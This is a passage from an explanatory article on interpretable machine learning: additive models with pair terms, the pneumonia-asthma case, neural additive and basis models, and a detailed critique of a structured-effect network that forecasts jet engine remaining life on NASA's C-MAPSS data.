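For a 45-year-old with the same temperature and blood pressure, the total is −0.47 and the probability 38%. Without the fever and low blood pressure, the two patients would have risks of about 14% and 8%. The age difference adds 0.62 to the log-odds in both comparisons, but this raises the risk by about 15 percentage points with the fever and low blood pressure and by 6 without them. A reader can therefore take the effect of age in log-odds directly from its curve, but needs the rest of the sum to convert it to percentage points.

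Whether features interact can depend on the scale. Lou and colleagues give the example of $\log(x_1^2 x_3)$, which equals the sum $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$ even though it looks like a joint effect of two features.

Caruana and colleagues also shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. Otherwise someone could add 5 to the age curve and subtract 5 from the temperature curve without changing any prediction. After the shift, a positive value means a higher risk than average. The shift fixes only the height of each curve, and when features are correlated, curves with different shapes may fit almost as well.

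### Fitting the curves one at a time

Lou and colleagues found in 2012 that boosting, which builds each curve in many small steps, was usually the most accurate way to fit the curves. Four invented days of electricity demand, in thousands of megawatts above or below the average, can show how boosting works.

| | Working day | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | +6 | +2 |
| Mild | 0 | −8 |

All shape functions start at zero. The computer begins with temperature and finds that the cold days average +4 and the mild days −4, so it makes these the values of the temperature function. It subtracts them from the data, which leaves residuals of +2 and −2 for the cold days and +4 and −4 for the mild ones. It then averages these residuals by type of day and gets +3 for working days and −3 for weekends, which become the values of the second function. After it subtracts these too, the residuals average zero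 for both cold and mild days, so the temperature function stays the same.

Because real temperatures take many values, the computer fits a very small decision tree to the residuals at each step. The tree divides the temperature range into two to four intervals and adds a constant in each. Hundreds of these steps build a detailed curve. Lou and colleagues averaged 100 trees at every step to reduce the influence of chance, and used held-back data to decide when to stop. Trees with more branches fitted the training data better but usually predicted worse.

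Statisticians traditionally used splines instead, which are smooth curves fitted with a penalty for bending too much. Splines look tidier, but they can miss sudden changes, such as at a freezing point or a bank's cut-off for loan applications. In the concrete data, the typical error was 5.7 with splines and 4.9 with trees, against 10.4 for a linear model. The two kinds of curve also had different slopes for coarse and fine aggregate over part of the range, so an engineer could draw different conclusions from the two models even though both are easy to read.

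### Adding pairs of features

The additive model of the four days leaves an error of 1,000 MW on each. Cold raises demand by 6,000 MW on a working day and by 10,000 MW at the weekend, but the model has only one function for temperature and gives 8,000 MW for both. The pair terms that Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013 deal with such interactions:

$$g(E[y]) = \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

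For the four days, the heat map of the pair term would be a two-by-two grid, with −1 for the cold working day and the mild weekend day, and +1 for the other two.

The difficulty is choosing the pairs. A model with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs, and one with 5,000 features has about 12.5 million. Fitting a proper term for each would take far too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a method called FAST that tries out a very crude term instead. It starts from the residuals of the additive model. For each pair, it cuts the range of both features once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and uses the mean residual in each quadrant as the prediction. It tries the possible positions for the cuts and keeps the ones that reduce the squared error most. If quadrant $r$ contains $n_r$ cases whose residuals add up to $S_r$, the reduction is

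$$\sum_{r=1}^{4} \frac{S_r^2}{n_r}$$

For the four days, each quadrant contains a single residual of +1 or −1, so the reduction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, all of the remaining squared error. If two features do not interact, the curves already account for their effects, the residuals in every quadrant average about zero, and the pair gets a low score.

FAST sorts each feature into a few bins and keeps running totals, so it doesn't have to reread the data for every cut. In a test on 10,000 artificial cases with 11 truly interacting pairs, it ranked ten of those pairs at the top, and the ranking itself took less than a second. A more thorough method found all 11 but took almost a week. FAST does worse when there are many features and few cases. With 100 features, it needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well. Correlated features can also cause errors. If feature 6 closely follows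 feature 1, FAST may select features 2 and 6 when the true interaction is between 2 and 1. In Lou and colleagues' test, fitting all the selected pairs together removed most of the false pair's weight.

### The results of 2012 and 2013

Both studies compared additive models with random forests, which average the predictions of many large decision trees and are practically impossible to read. The table shows average errors relative to an additive model, so lower is better. That additive model used splines in the 2012 study and trees in the 2013 study, so the figures can't be compared across years.

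| Study | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, all tasks | 1.45 | 1.00 with splines, 0.95 with the best trees | not tested | 0.84 |
| 2013, predicting numbers | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2013, predicting categories | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

In 2012, the best additive models closed about four fifths of the gap between linear models and random forests, and in 2013 the pairs closed most of what remained. These averages hide large differences between datasets. On the concrete data, curves alone did as well as a random forest. But in telling whether a printed letter came from the first or the second half of the alphabet, the best additive model of 2012 was wrong 17% of the time and the random forest only 6%. Pairs reduced the additive model's error to 9%. Pairs evidently help a lot on some problems and very little on others, since more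 than half of the average gain from them in 2013 came from two of the ten datasets, the letters and a telecommunications problem.

Pairwise terms also make a model longer to read. For half of the datasets, Lou and colleagues included the 1,000 pairs that FAST ranked highest. The telecommunications data have about 50 features, so each feature appears in about 40 heat maps on average, and a reader has to combine its curve with all of them to know what it does. At a minute per map, looking through all 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours.

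Such a model is readable term by term but not as a whole. Lou and colleagues wrote in 2012 that even linear models become less intelligible when they have hundreds of terms. In 2013 they suggested sorting the terms by the typical size of their contribution, $\sqrt{E[f^2]}$, and concentrating on the largest. This helps, but a reader who stops after the top 20 has read only a summary of the model. The experiments also don't show how many pairs were needed to reach the reported accuracy, because Lou and colleagues thought searching for the best number would take too much computation.

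### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model of 2015 needed only ten pairs. It goes back to a mid-1990s project on health care costs, which tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately, but another method produced a readable rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

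The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If a hospital had relied on the rule and sent them home, it would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk of dying.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature. They still decided against the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, a network might have treated pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. The researchers chose logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which they could change the weight for asthma directly.

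Caruana and colleagues returned to these records, using 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model has 46 curves and ten heat maps. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest and 84.3% for logistic regression. The differences are small, but the readable model lost no accuracy on this problem.

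The term for asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get care earlier or more intensively. A doctor who sees such a term can easily repair it, either by setting it to zero so that the condition no longer affects the prediction, or by redrawing it so that the condition raises the predicted risk.

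Neither repair shows how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who stay at home, because the records contain little information about them. How far to raise the redrawn term is a medical judgement. Other features, such as wheezing, may also capture part of the same effect. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, recommend keeping a troublesome feature during training and removing its curve afterwards, because correlated features are more likely to take over its effect if the model is trained without it.

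Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out in slides that the original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they now receive. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide on that care.

The curve for heart rate revealed a gap in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Staff had apparently considered such rates normal and entered zero, as they did for 91% of patients. The curve for age showed a jump in risk at 67, but not the reason for it. Caruana and colleagues guessed that many people had recently retired and that their health insurance or habits had changed.

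A doctor who looked only at the age curve would underestimate the risk for the youngest cancer patients. The curve shows a low risk for young patients, but the heat map for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients with cancer.

A post-hoc method such as a partial dependence plot might also have exposed the asthma problem by showing the neural network's lower risk for asthma, if someone had thought to draw it. The additive model has two advantages over such a plot. Its 56 terms are the whole model, so a patient reader can check them all, and changing one term changes the sum by exactly as much as the reader expects.

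These advantages shrink as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They show only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted probability of 93%, which is about 4.95 points above the average on the log-odds scale. The six terms shown for that patient, mostly counts of recent hospital stays, add up to 1.49 points, so more than two thirds of the difference comes from terms that are not shown. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 are relevant to a given patient.

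### Neural additive models

Neural networks can also be additive. Agarwal and colleagues use a separate small network for each shape function. Each network takes only one feature, such as age, and outputs the number that this feature adds to the sum. In one version, each network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which makes 6,401 adjustable numbers per feature.

The computer trains all the networks together, unlike boosting, which works on one curve at a time. It runs the networks on a batch of cases, adds their outputs and compares the totals with the known outcomes. Then it uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it.

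No one could make sense of the network's 6,401 numbers, but it has only one input, so a computer can run it for every age from 18 to 106 and plot the results. The plot shows everything the network does. A partial dependence plot of an ordinary network can hide interactions between inputs, but an additive model has no interactions. If the prediction is $f_1(t) + f_2(c)$, averaging over $c$ gives $f_1(t)$ plus a constant.

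This complicates Lipton's idea of decomposability. The network as a whole has a clear meaning, the contribution of age, but its individual numbers have no meaning that a person can grasp, so a strict reader would say the model isn't decomposable. The model is readable because of the restriction on what goes into each network, and the size of the network hardly matters.

Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks tend to draw curves that are too smooth. They therefore also tried units that compute

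$$h(x) = f\bigl(e^{w}(x-b)\bigr)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are adjustable and $f$ is a simple fixed function. Because $w$ is in the exponent, a small change in it can make the curve much steeper, which helps the network to fit sudden jumps. To keep it from fitting random noise as well, they penalise large outputs and randomly switch off units, or entire features, during training. They also train many copies of the model and plot all their curves together. Where the curves spread apart, there are usually few data.

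Neural additive models were about as accurate as boosted trees. For house prices in California, their typical error was 0.562, compared with 0.557 for boosted trees, 0.728 for a linear model and 0.492 for an unrestricted network. Their main advantage is flexibility, since they can, for instance, predict several outcomes at once or form part of a larger network.

### Sharing curves between features

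A separate network for every feature becomes expensive when there are many features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, use a single network that produces about 100 basic curves, and build every shape function by mixing them:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i)$$

Here $h_k$ is one of the $B$ shared curves and $a_{ik}$ is its weight for feature $i$. With ten features, the shared version and separate networks each have about 64,000 adjustable numbers. With 1,000 features, separate networks have 6.4 million and the shared version has about 164,000. Each feature still has its own curve, so the model is just as easy to plot.

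Sharing also makes the curves more stable. Radenovic and colleagues trained both kinds of model 100 times on the California data, changing only the random starting values. The curves from separate networks varied by 0.99 on average and those from the shared network by 0.20, and the difference was greatest where there were few data. This matters because a reader's conclusions should not depend on the random starting values. Stable curves can still be wrong, because 100 runs with the same design may all produce the same error.

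Radenovic and colleagues also tested terms that combine more than two features. In a task to identify types of forest, a model with pairs of features was right 89.1% of the time, one with groups of three 96.3%, and an unrestricted network 96.9%. They still do not call the model with groups of three interpretable, because such terms are very hard to visualise. Lou and colleagues also judge interpretability by whether terms can be visualised.

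### Fewer terms and simpler shapes

Much of the more recent work tries to make additive models shorter or simpler. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the number of curves and heat maps in advance. At the start of training, the input to each curve is a weighted mixture of all the features. The weights gradually concentrate on one feature, and the computer then fixes that choice and continues to train the curve. The same process selects the two features for each pair term.

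This makes it practical to include pairs for data with thousands of features, but a model with very few terms can lose accuracy. On 784-pixel images of clothing, accuracy was 82.0% with 50 curves, 86.0% with 500 and 86.3% with all 784. Adding 500 pairs to the 500 curves raised it to 89.5%. Kishimoto and colleagues say that their method does not compromise interpretability, which is true compared with a model that uses every feature. But 500 curves are still too many to take in, and a reader learns almost nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel.

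Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to the curves themselves. Boosted trees and neural networks often produce such irregular curves and heat maps that people cannot compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's bivariate additive models therefore allow only one simple shape, a single hill or valley over two features:

$$f(z) = a \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-b)^{T} C^{-1} (z-b)\right)$$

The vector $z$ contains the two features, $a$ is the height of the hill (negative for a valley), $b$ is its centre, and $C$ sets its width and direction. In the version that Koike tested, the hill can also be steeper on one side than the other. The model selects the pairs of features during training.

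A model of survival on the Titanic has three such terms. One raises the chances of women in first class, one lowers those of adults in third class, and one raises those of women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the sum is −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

Accuracy with 15 terms is mixed. For bicycle hire, where features interact strongly, the error was 66, compared with 100 for boosted trees without pairs and 49 for boosted trees with pairs. For California house prices, the error was 0.589, slightly worse than 0.550 for boosted trees without pairs.

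Koike did not test whether people understand the hills better than the irregular curves, although they probably do. The disadvantage of the hills is that they can hide real irregularities. A single smooth hill could not have shown the jump in risk at 67 or the strange gap in the heart rates. A designer has to decide whether readers mainly need to understand the model or to find oddities in the data, because the two aims call for different curves.

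### Relaxing the sum

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, keep one number per feature but allow the other features to influence it. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, which see only that feature. A gate that sees all the features decides how much weight each expert gets. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}(x_1, \dots, x_n)\, g_{ik}(x_i)$$

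where $g_{ik}$ is the output of expert $k$ and the weights $r_{ik}$ are positive and add up to 1.

In an artificial example, the outcome follows a wave as $x_1$ increases, but a second feature turns the wave upside down in half of the cases. An ordinary additive model averages the two waves into an almost straight line. A model with experts can fit both waves and use the gate to select between them.

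The reader now sees a band instead of a curve. Since the contribution is a weighted average of the experts' outputs, it lies between the lowest and the highest of them, whatever values the other features take. A penalty on disagreement between the experts narrows the band, and a strong enough penalty makes the model fully additive. Xiong and colleagues measure the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that depends on the feature's own value, averaged over all features. On the California data, this share was 56% at their recommended setting, with an error of 0.451. When they raised the penalty until the share reached 100%, the error rose to 0.582.

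Xiong and colleagues argue that the model remains easy to explain because it needs only one plot per feature. But at the accurate setting, nearly half of the variation in the contributions comes from the gate, and the plot does not show how the gate works. The result for a single case looks much like a SHAP chart, with one number per feature, and each number also depends on the other features. Unlike SHAP values, these numbers are what the model adds up, so they are faithful. But they cannot be read from the feature alone, and they would probably not meet Lou and colleagues' definition of interpretability.

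Other networks keep the readable terms intact and add an unrestricted remainder:

$$\text{prediction} = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n) + r(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Kraus and Feuerriegel's structured-effect network for engine life has a remainder of this kind. Neural additive and neural basis models have no remainder, so their plots describe the whole model. When a model has a remainder, each plot still describes its own term exactly, but the remainder can use the same feature and partly cancel that term's effect. Suppose a readable term adds 2,400 MW for each degree of cold while the remainder subtracts 1,000 MW. The forecast then rises by only 1,400 MW per degree, and someone who read only the first term would greatly overestimate the effect of cold.

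The designer can keep the model largely readable by capping the size of the remainder. If the remainder can never add or subtract more than 500 MW, the readable terms determine every forecast to within 500 MW, even if nobody understands how the remainder works. Gated experts have such limits built in, because their bands show how far the other features can move each contribution.

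## Is the structured-effect network for engine life interpretable?

Kraus and Feuerriegel's structured-effect network adds two readable terms to an unrestricted neural network, without limiting how much the neural network can contribute. It forecasts a jet engine's remaining useful life, the number of cycles (roughly, flights) left before the engine fails. With a good forecast, an airline can repair the engine before it fails without giving up months of useful service.

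### The engines

The engine data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates how a turbofan engine wears out and adds noise to the sensor readings. Kraus and Feuerriegel used 100 engines for training and another 100 for testing, with readings from 21 sensors at every cycle. The training engines run until they fail. Each test engine's record stops some time before failure, and the model has to forecast how many cycles remain.

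According to Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework*, the training engines lasted between 128 and 362 cycles, and the test records stop after 31 to 303. All the engines run under one set of operating conditions and, according to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, share one fault, wear in the high-pressure compressor. This makes the problem much simpler than forecasting for a real fleet, where engines fly different routes and fail in different ways.

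### Three terms

The model's forecast at cycle $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = \lambda(t) + \beta^{T} X_t + \text{RNN}(X_1, \dots, X_t;\, t)$$

where $X_t$ contains the sensor readings at that cycle. The first term, $\lambda(t)$, is a lifetime curve that depends only on the engine's age. The second is a linear term, which multiplies each reading by a coefficient and adds up the results. The third is a recurrent neural network. It goes through the engine's whole sensor history one cycle at a time, carrying a set of numbers forward from each cycle to the next, and it also receives the age $t$.

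The lifetime curve gives the remaining life an engineer would expect from an engine's age alone. Suppose four earlier engines lasted 150, 180, 220 and 250 cycles. The expected life of a new engine is their average, 200 cycles. An engine that has already run for 200 cycles has outlasted the two weakest. The other two lasted 235 cycles on average, so the engine's expected remaining life is 35 cycles rather than zero.

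In general, if $Z$ is an engine's total life and $S(u)$ is the probability that an engine lasts longer than $u$ cycles, then

$$\lambda(t) = E[Z \mid Z > t] - t = \frac{1}{S(t)} \int_t^{\infty} S(u)\, du$$

The integral adds up the future cycles, each weighted by the chance that an engine of age $t$ will still be running. Half of the four engines are still running at 200 cycles. The integral is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 30 = 17.5$, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 35 again.

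With so few engines, the curve would jump each time one of them failed. Fitting a smooth distribution to the lifetimes avoids this. In their most accurate model, Kraus and Feuerriegel use the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The curve is then

$$\lambda(t) = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}\, \frac{\Phi(\sigma - k)}{\Phi(-k)} - t, \qquad k = \frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

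where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If half of all engines last more than 200 cycles and $\sigma$ is 0.22 (both invented), an engine can expect another 105 cycles at age 100, 41 at age 200 and 28 at age 300. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

The lifetime curve gives two engines of the same age the same forecast, even if one has been treated carefully and the other is badly worn. Any difference between the network's forecasts for them has to come from the two sensor terms.

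### Estimating the coefficients and their uncertainty

Kraus and Feuerriegel estimate the model with variational Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution that says which values of a parameter are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The data turn this into a posterior, which says which values are plausible afterwards. For a model with a neural network in it, nobody can calculate the exact posterior, so the computer searches a family of simple distributions for the one that comes closest. It adjusts the approximation $q$ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

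$$E_{q}[\log p(\text{data} \mid \theta)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p(\theta)$ for the prior. The first part favors parameters that fit the data. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures and penalizes how far the approximation is from the prior, so the approximation moves away from the prior only where the data justify it.

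Each coefficient therefore has a mean and a standard deviation. If a sensor's coefficient has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its value is almost certainly between −4 and −2. An ordinary neural network doesn't give such ranges for its thousands of weights, and they would mean little to an engineer if it did.

The ranges may be too narrow, however. The approximation commonly treats the parameters as independent, but many engine readings rise and fall together. If the true posterior for two coefficients is a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, an independent approximation gives each coefficient only $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or 44%, of its true standard deviation.

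### Accuracy

The table gives each method's mean absolute error, the average size of its forecast errors regardless of their sign. The last column compares this error with that of the plain recurrent network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network.

| Method | Error in cycles | Above the plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Average life | 45.060 | 303% |
| Log-normal lifetime curve | 27.409 | 145% |
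| Best random forest | 17.793 | 59% |
| Structured-effect network, raw sensor readings | 15.061 | 35% |
| Structured-effect network, best version | 13.267 | 19% |
| Plain recurrent network | 11.188 | – |

The best structured-effect network has an error 51.6% below that of the lifetime curve. It closes 87% of the gap in error between the easily read curve and the opaque plain network. That is a good result for a partly interpretable model, but the plain network is still more accurate by about two cycles per forecast, so the added structure reduced accuracy in this experiment.

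The mean absolute error also treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, although forecasting 20 cycles too many is far more dangerous than forecasting 20 too few. Many later studies of these engines add a score that gives a penalty of $e^{d/10} - 1$ to a forecast that is $d$ cycles too high and $e^{d/13} - 1$ to one that is $d$ cycles too low. The penalty for an error of 20 cycles is then 6.4 if the forecast is too high and 3.7 if it is too low. Two models with the same mean absolute error can differ considerably on this score.

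### Which model does the coefficient table describe?

Kraus and Feuerriegel print a table of coefficients so that readers can inspect the linear term. The table lists the 21 raw sensors, so it apparently describes the version with an error of 15.061. The best version replaces the raw readings with engineered features, such as the skewness of a sensor's history, and these lower the error by 11.9%.

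So the most accurate version and the version that readers can inspect are different models. The inspectable version still beats the random forest by 15%, but its error is 35% above the plain network's, almost twice the gap for the most accurate version.

The table also gives one coefficient a t-statistic of 24.933 and a P-value of 0.486, which are incompatible. A t-statistic measures how many standard deviations an estimate lies from zero, and a value of 25 would make the P-value practically zero. A P-value of 0.486 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.7. At least one of the two figures is therefore wrong, and readers can't tell from the table whether the sensor almost certainly matters or may well have no effect.

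The "standardized" coefficients are also doubtful. Analysts normally standardize a coefficient by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the sensor's readings, which shows how much a typical change in the sensor moves the forecast. The numbers in the table instead equal the coefficient's mean multiplied by its own posterior standard deviation. A coefficient with a mean of 10 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 would score 1, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 would score 20. The ranking therefore favours the most uncertain coefficients.

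The uncertainty estimates seem to be more trustworthy. Hossain and colleagues list seven sensors (1, 5, 6, 10, 16, 18 and 19) whose readings hardly change during an engine's life. The effect of a constant reading on remaining life cannot be estimated, so its coefficient should stay very uncertain. In the 2019 table, the coefficients with a standard deviation near 2 are those of sensors 1, 5, 10, 16, 18 and 19, which are all of the flat sensors except sensor 6. An engineer who reads the standard deviations correctly would ignore these coefficients.

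The text also swaps two percentages for improvement over average life. It reports 60.51% for the recurrent network, but that is the random forest's figure, and the recurrent network's is 75.17%. None of this affects the main errors in the table above. These details come from the July 2019 preprint, so anyone relying on a single coefficient should check it against the published journal version.

### Reading the forecast for one engine

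Kraus and Feuerriegel illustrate the model by plotting its three terms for one engine over time. Using invented numbers and the lifetime curve from the earlier example, we can show how an engineer would use such a chart.

| Age | Lifetime curve | Linear term | Recurrent network | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41 | −12 | +3 | 32 |
| 220 | 36 | −24 | −1 | 11 |

The forecast has dropped by 21 cycles although the engine has flown only 20. Age explains just 5 of the 21, because the lifetime curve is already flattening. The linear term explains 12, and the engineer can look up which sensors are responsible. The last 4 come from the recurrent network, and the engineer knows how much the network's contribution changed but not why.

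The three numbers are faithful, since they are exactly what the model adds up.

Kraus and Feuerriegel argue that the readable terms contribute most to the model's forecasts, and they support this with a score for each component. The two readable terms, the lifetime curve and the linear term, score 0.175 and 0.408, while the recurrent network scores 0.064. Together, the readable terms score about nine times as much as the network, which is the best evidence for calling the model interpretable.

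The scores are hard to interpret, though. They add up to 0.647, so they are not shares of a whole. This need not be a mistake. When two components vary together,

$$\text{Var}(a + b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b)$$

and the last part belongs to neither of them alone. In a worn engine, the lifetime curve and the linear term are both likely to fall.

The linear term also scores more than twice as high as the lifetime curve, although the text emphasises the curve. The score and the emphasis could both be reasonable. In the invented example, the curve supplies most of the cycles in the forecast, but the linear term accounts for most of the change from one forecast to the next.

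A more serious problem is that the formula for the scores does not match its description. According to the text, the formula compares each component with the actual remaining life, which would show which components predict well. But the formula uses the model's forecasts instead, so it shows only how much each component contributes to them, and a component could make up a large part of every forecast and still be wrong.

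Even a correct average would not limit the network's contribution for a particular engine. The network could add nothing for 95 engines and 60 cycles for the other five, an average of only three cycles, but those five might be the ones that fail in service. An engineer would see the 60 cycles in the chart, which is an advantage over a plain network, but could not tell whether they were justified.

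### The model under each definition

Whether the structured-effect network is interpretable depends mostly on its recurrent network. The model clearly lacks simulatability, the first of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. An engineer could read the lifetime curve off a graph and do the linear term's 21 multiplications in a few minutes, but nobody could work through 200 cycles of readings in a recurrent network by hand. The model also lacks algorithmic transparency, since there is no proof that training a recurrent network reaches a unique best solution.

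The network only partly meets the criterion of decomposability. The lifetime curve meets it easily, but the linear term is less clear because the data do not include sensor names. For the raw readings, these are easy to fill in because the meanings are available elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, describe sensor 11 as a static pressure and sensor 4 as an exhaust temperature. Even with the sensors named, the engineered features of the best version, such as kurtosis, remain hard to interpret.

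The model also does not meet Lou and colleagues' definition. Each sensor affects the prediction through both its coefficient and the network, so the coefficient alone does not show what the sensor contributes. Without the network, the model would meet the definition.

Rudin's view most easily allows the model to count as interpretable, because the lifetime curve gives it a form useful to maintenance planners, who already work with such curves. The comparison with Rudin's bird classifier gives weaker support, because the engine model's opaque part bypasses the readable terms and changes the forecast directly, whereas the classifier's opaque layers feed into readable comparisons that alone determine the result.

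The model cannot meet Kraus and Feuerriegel's own demand for complete transparency because one of its three terms is a black box. People can read the other two terms and the form of the sum. The model is therefore partly interpretable, more so than a plain network with a chart attached but less so than the 2019 paper claims.

### Later work on the same engines

More recent models are more accurate, but their errors are not directly comparable with those of 2019. *CruiseBench* (2026) describes a common practice of capping the remaining life, often at 125 cycles, because a healthy engine shows few signs of how long it will last. If an engine has 145 cycles left and the model forecasts 120, the error is 25 cycles without that cap and 5 with it.

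Hossain and colleagues train four neural networks and use boosted trees to combine the four forecasts. With a cap of 125 and one forecast per test engine, they report a mean absolute error of 7.081 cycles, compared with 9.657 for their plain LSTM. The combination is even harder to interpret than the structured-effect network's remainder, because a reader would have to understand four networks and the trees that combine their forecasts.

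*Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Turbofan Engines* (Galchar, Goel and Kanu, 2026) compared simple and complex models with the same data preparation and a cap of 130. A linear model that used the last 30 cycles of 14 sensors had an error of 13.570, and an LSTM had 11.732. The linear model's error is 16% higher, a slightly smaller disadvantage than the structured-effect network had in 2019. The linear model has no opaque remainder, but it has 420 coefficients, one for every sensor at every cycle, so it isn't easy to understand either. The result raises the question of how much the recurrent network is needed on such simple data.

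Even these recent studies may not have scored their models on the same values. The standard deviation of the true remaining lives, calculated from each model's error and the share of variation it explains, is about 31 cycles for Hossain and colleagues and 41 for Galchar and colleagues, although both name the same 100 test engines. Their caps differ too little to explain this, so small differences between published errors on this dataset deserve little weight.

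Much of the later work relies on post-hoc explanations. *Temporal convolutional and fusional transformer model with Bi-LSTM encoder-decoder* (2025) reports an error of 7.94 cycles and uses SHAP to rank the sensors. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) calls heatmaps of a neural network "interpretable". Both models are explainable but not interpretable in the 2019 usage.

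Nguyen and colleagues tested how far engineers can trust such heatmaps. They trained an LSTM and a transformer, a network whose "attention" weights set how much it draws on each cycle. For the LSTM, they produced heatmaps with two methods. Occlusion sets small patches of the data to zero and measures how the forecast changes. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each reading as the readings move from zero to their actual values. For the transformer, they used the attention weights.

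Nguyen and colleagues then deleted the 20% of readings that each heatmap marked as most important. This changed the forecast by about 35 cycles for occlusion and integrated gradients but by only 13 for attention. Deleting important readings should change the forecast a lot, so attention did poorly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the methods explained different networks and the attention map can highlight cycles but not sensors. They also don't report what happens when readings are deleted at random, which would show how good a change of 35 cycles is.

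The most important result from Nguyen and colleagues is that the heatmaps depend on the training run. Small amounts of noise in the readings hardly changed them, with rank correlations of about 0.98. But a second LSTM, trained from a different random start, produced heatmaps that agreed only moderately with the first one's, at 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. An engineer could therefore be told to inspect different parts of the same engine depending on which copy of the network the airline installed. The disagreement may reflect a real difference between the two networks rather than a fault in the heatmaps, but it is a problem for the engineer either way. The structured-effect network's remainder is also a recurrent network, so its heatmaps would probably vary between training runs too.

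Other researchers try to build physical meaning into the model. In *Interpretable prognostics with concept bottleneck models*, Forest, Rombach and Fink (2025) propose networks that first estimate quantities people have names for and then forecast from those estimates. An engineer can check the estimates, although the step from the sensors to the estimates remains opaque.

Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, go further and use no neural network. Their model has 411 if-then rules with categories such as "high" and "low" that shade into each other. The first rules estimate the condition of individual components from named sensors. One rule infers a small loss of compressor efficiency from a high temperature, one low pressure and one medium pressure. Further rules turn these estimates into damage scores between 0 and 1, combine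 the scores for each of the engine's two shafts, and convert the result into remaining life.

Henry and colleagues point out that an interpretable model needs meaningful quantities as well as few, simple rules. If a computer adjusted all the rules at once to improve the forecast, a number labelled "compressor efficiency" might no longer measure efficiency and instead become whatever value best predicted failure. They therefore fit the component estimates to the simulator's true values, freeze them, and then fit the forecast.

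The model's structure helps to explain its mistakes. When Henry and colleagues left out all engines with an isolated fan fault during training and then tested the model on them, its typical error was 19.6 cycles, compared with 10 to 13 for the other faults. The damage scores rise only part of the way as the fan wears out, because the average readings at cruising altitude do not reflect the fan's condition well enough, so the forecasts are too optimistic. A plain network could make the same error without any sign that it had not detected the damage.

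These results come from N-CMAPSS, a newer and more realistic dataset, so they cannot be compared with the 2019 results. Across all faults, the rules had a typical error of 11.5 cycles with 333 parameters. The closest comparison Henry and colleagues found was a neural network with 10,631 parameters and an error of 8.2 cycles. The two studies used different features and different caps on remaining life. The cap lowered the rules' error, so the real difference may be larger.

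## How do other neural forecasters divide a forecast into parts?

The lifetime curve in Kraus and Feuerriegel's engine model suits machines that wear out. Sales and electricity prices have no such lifetime, so forecasters divide them into other parts. Some models add up patterns over time, such as growth and seasonal changes. Others add up the effects of known influences, such as promotions or wind, or the contributions of particular past periods.

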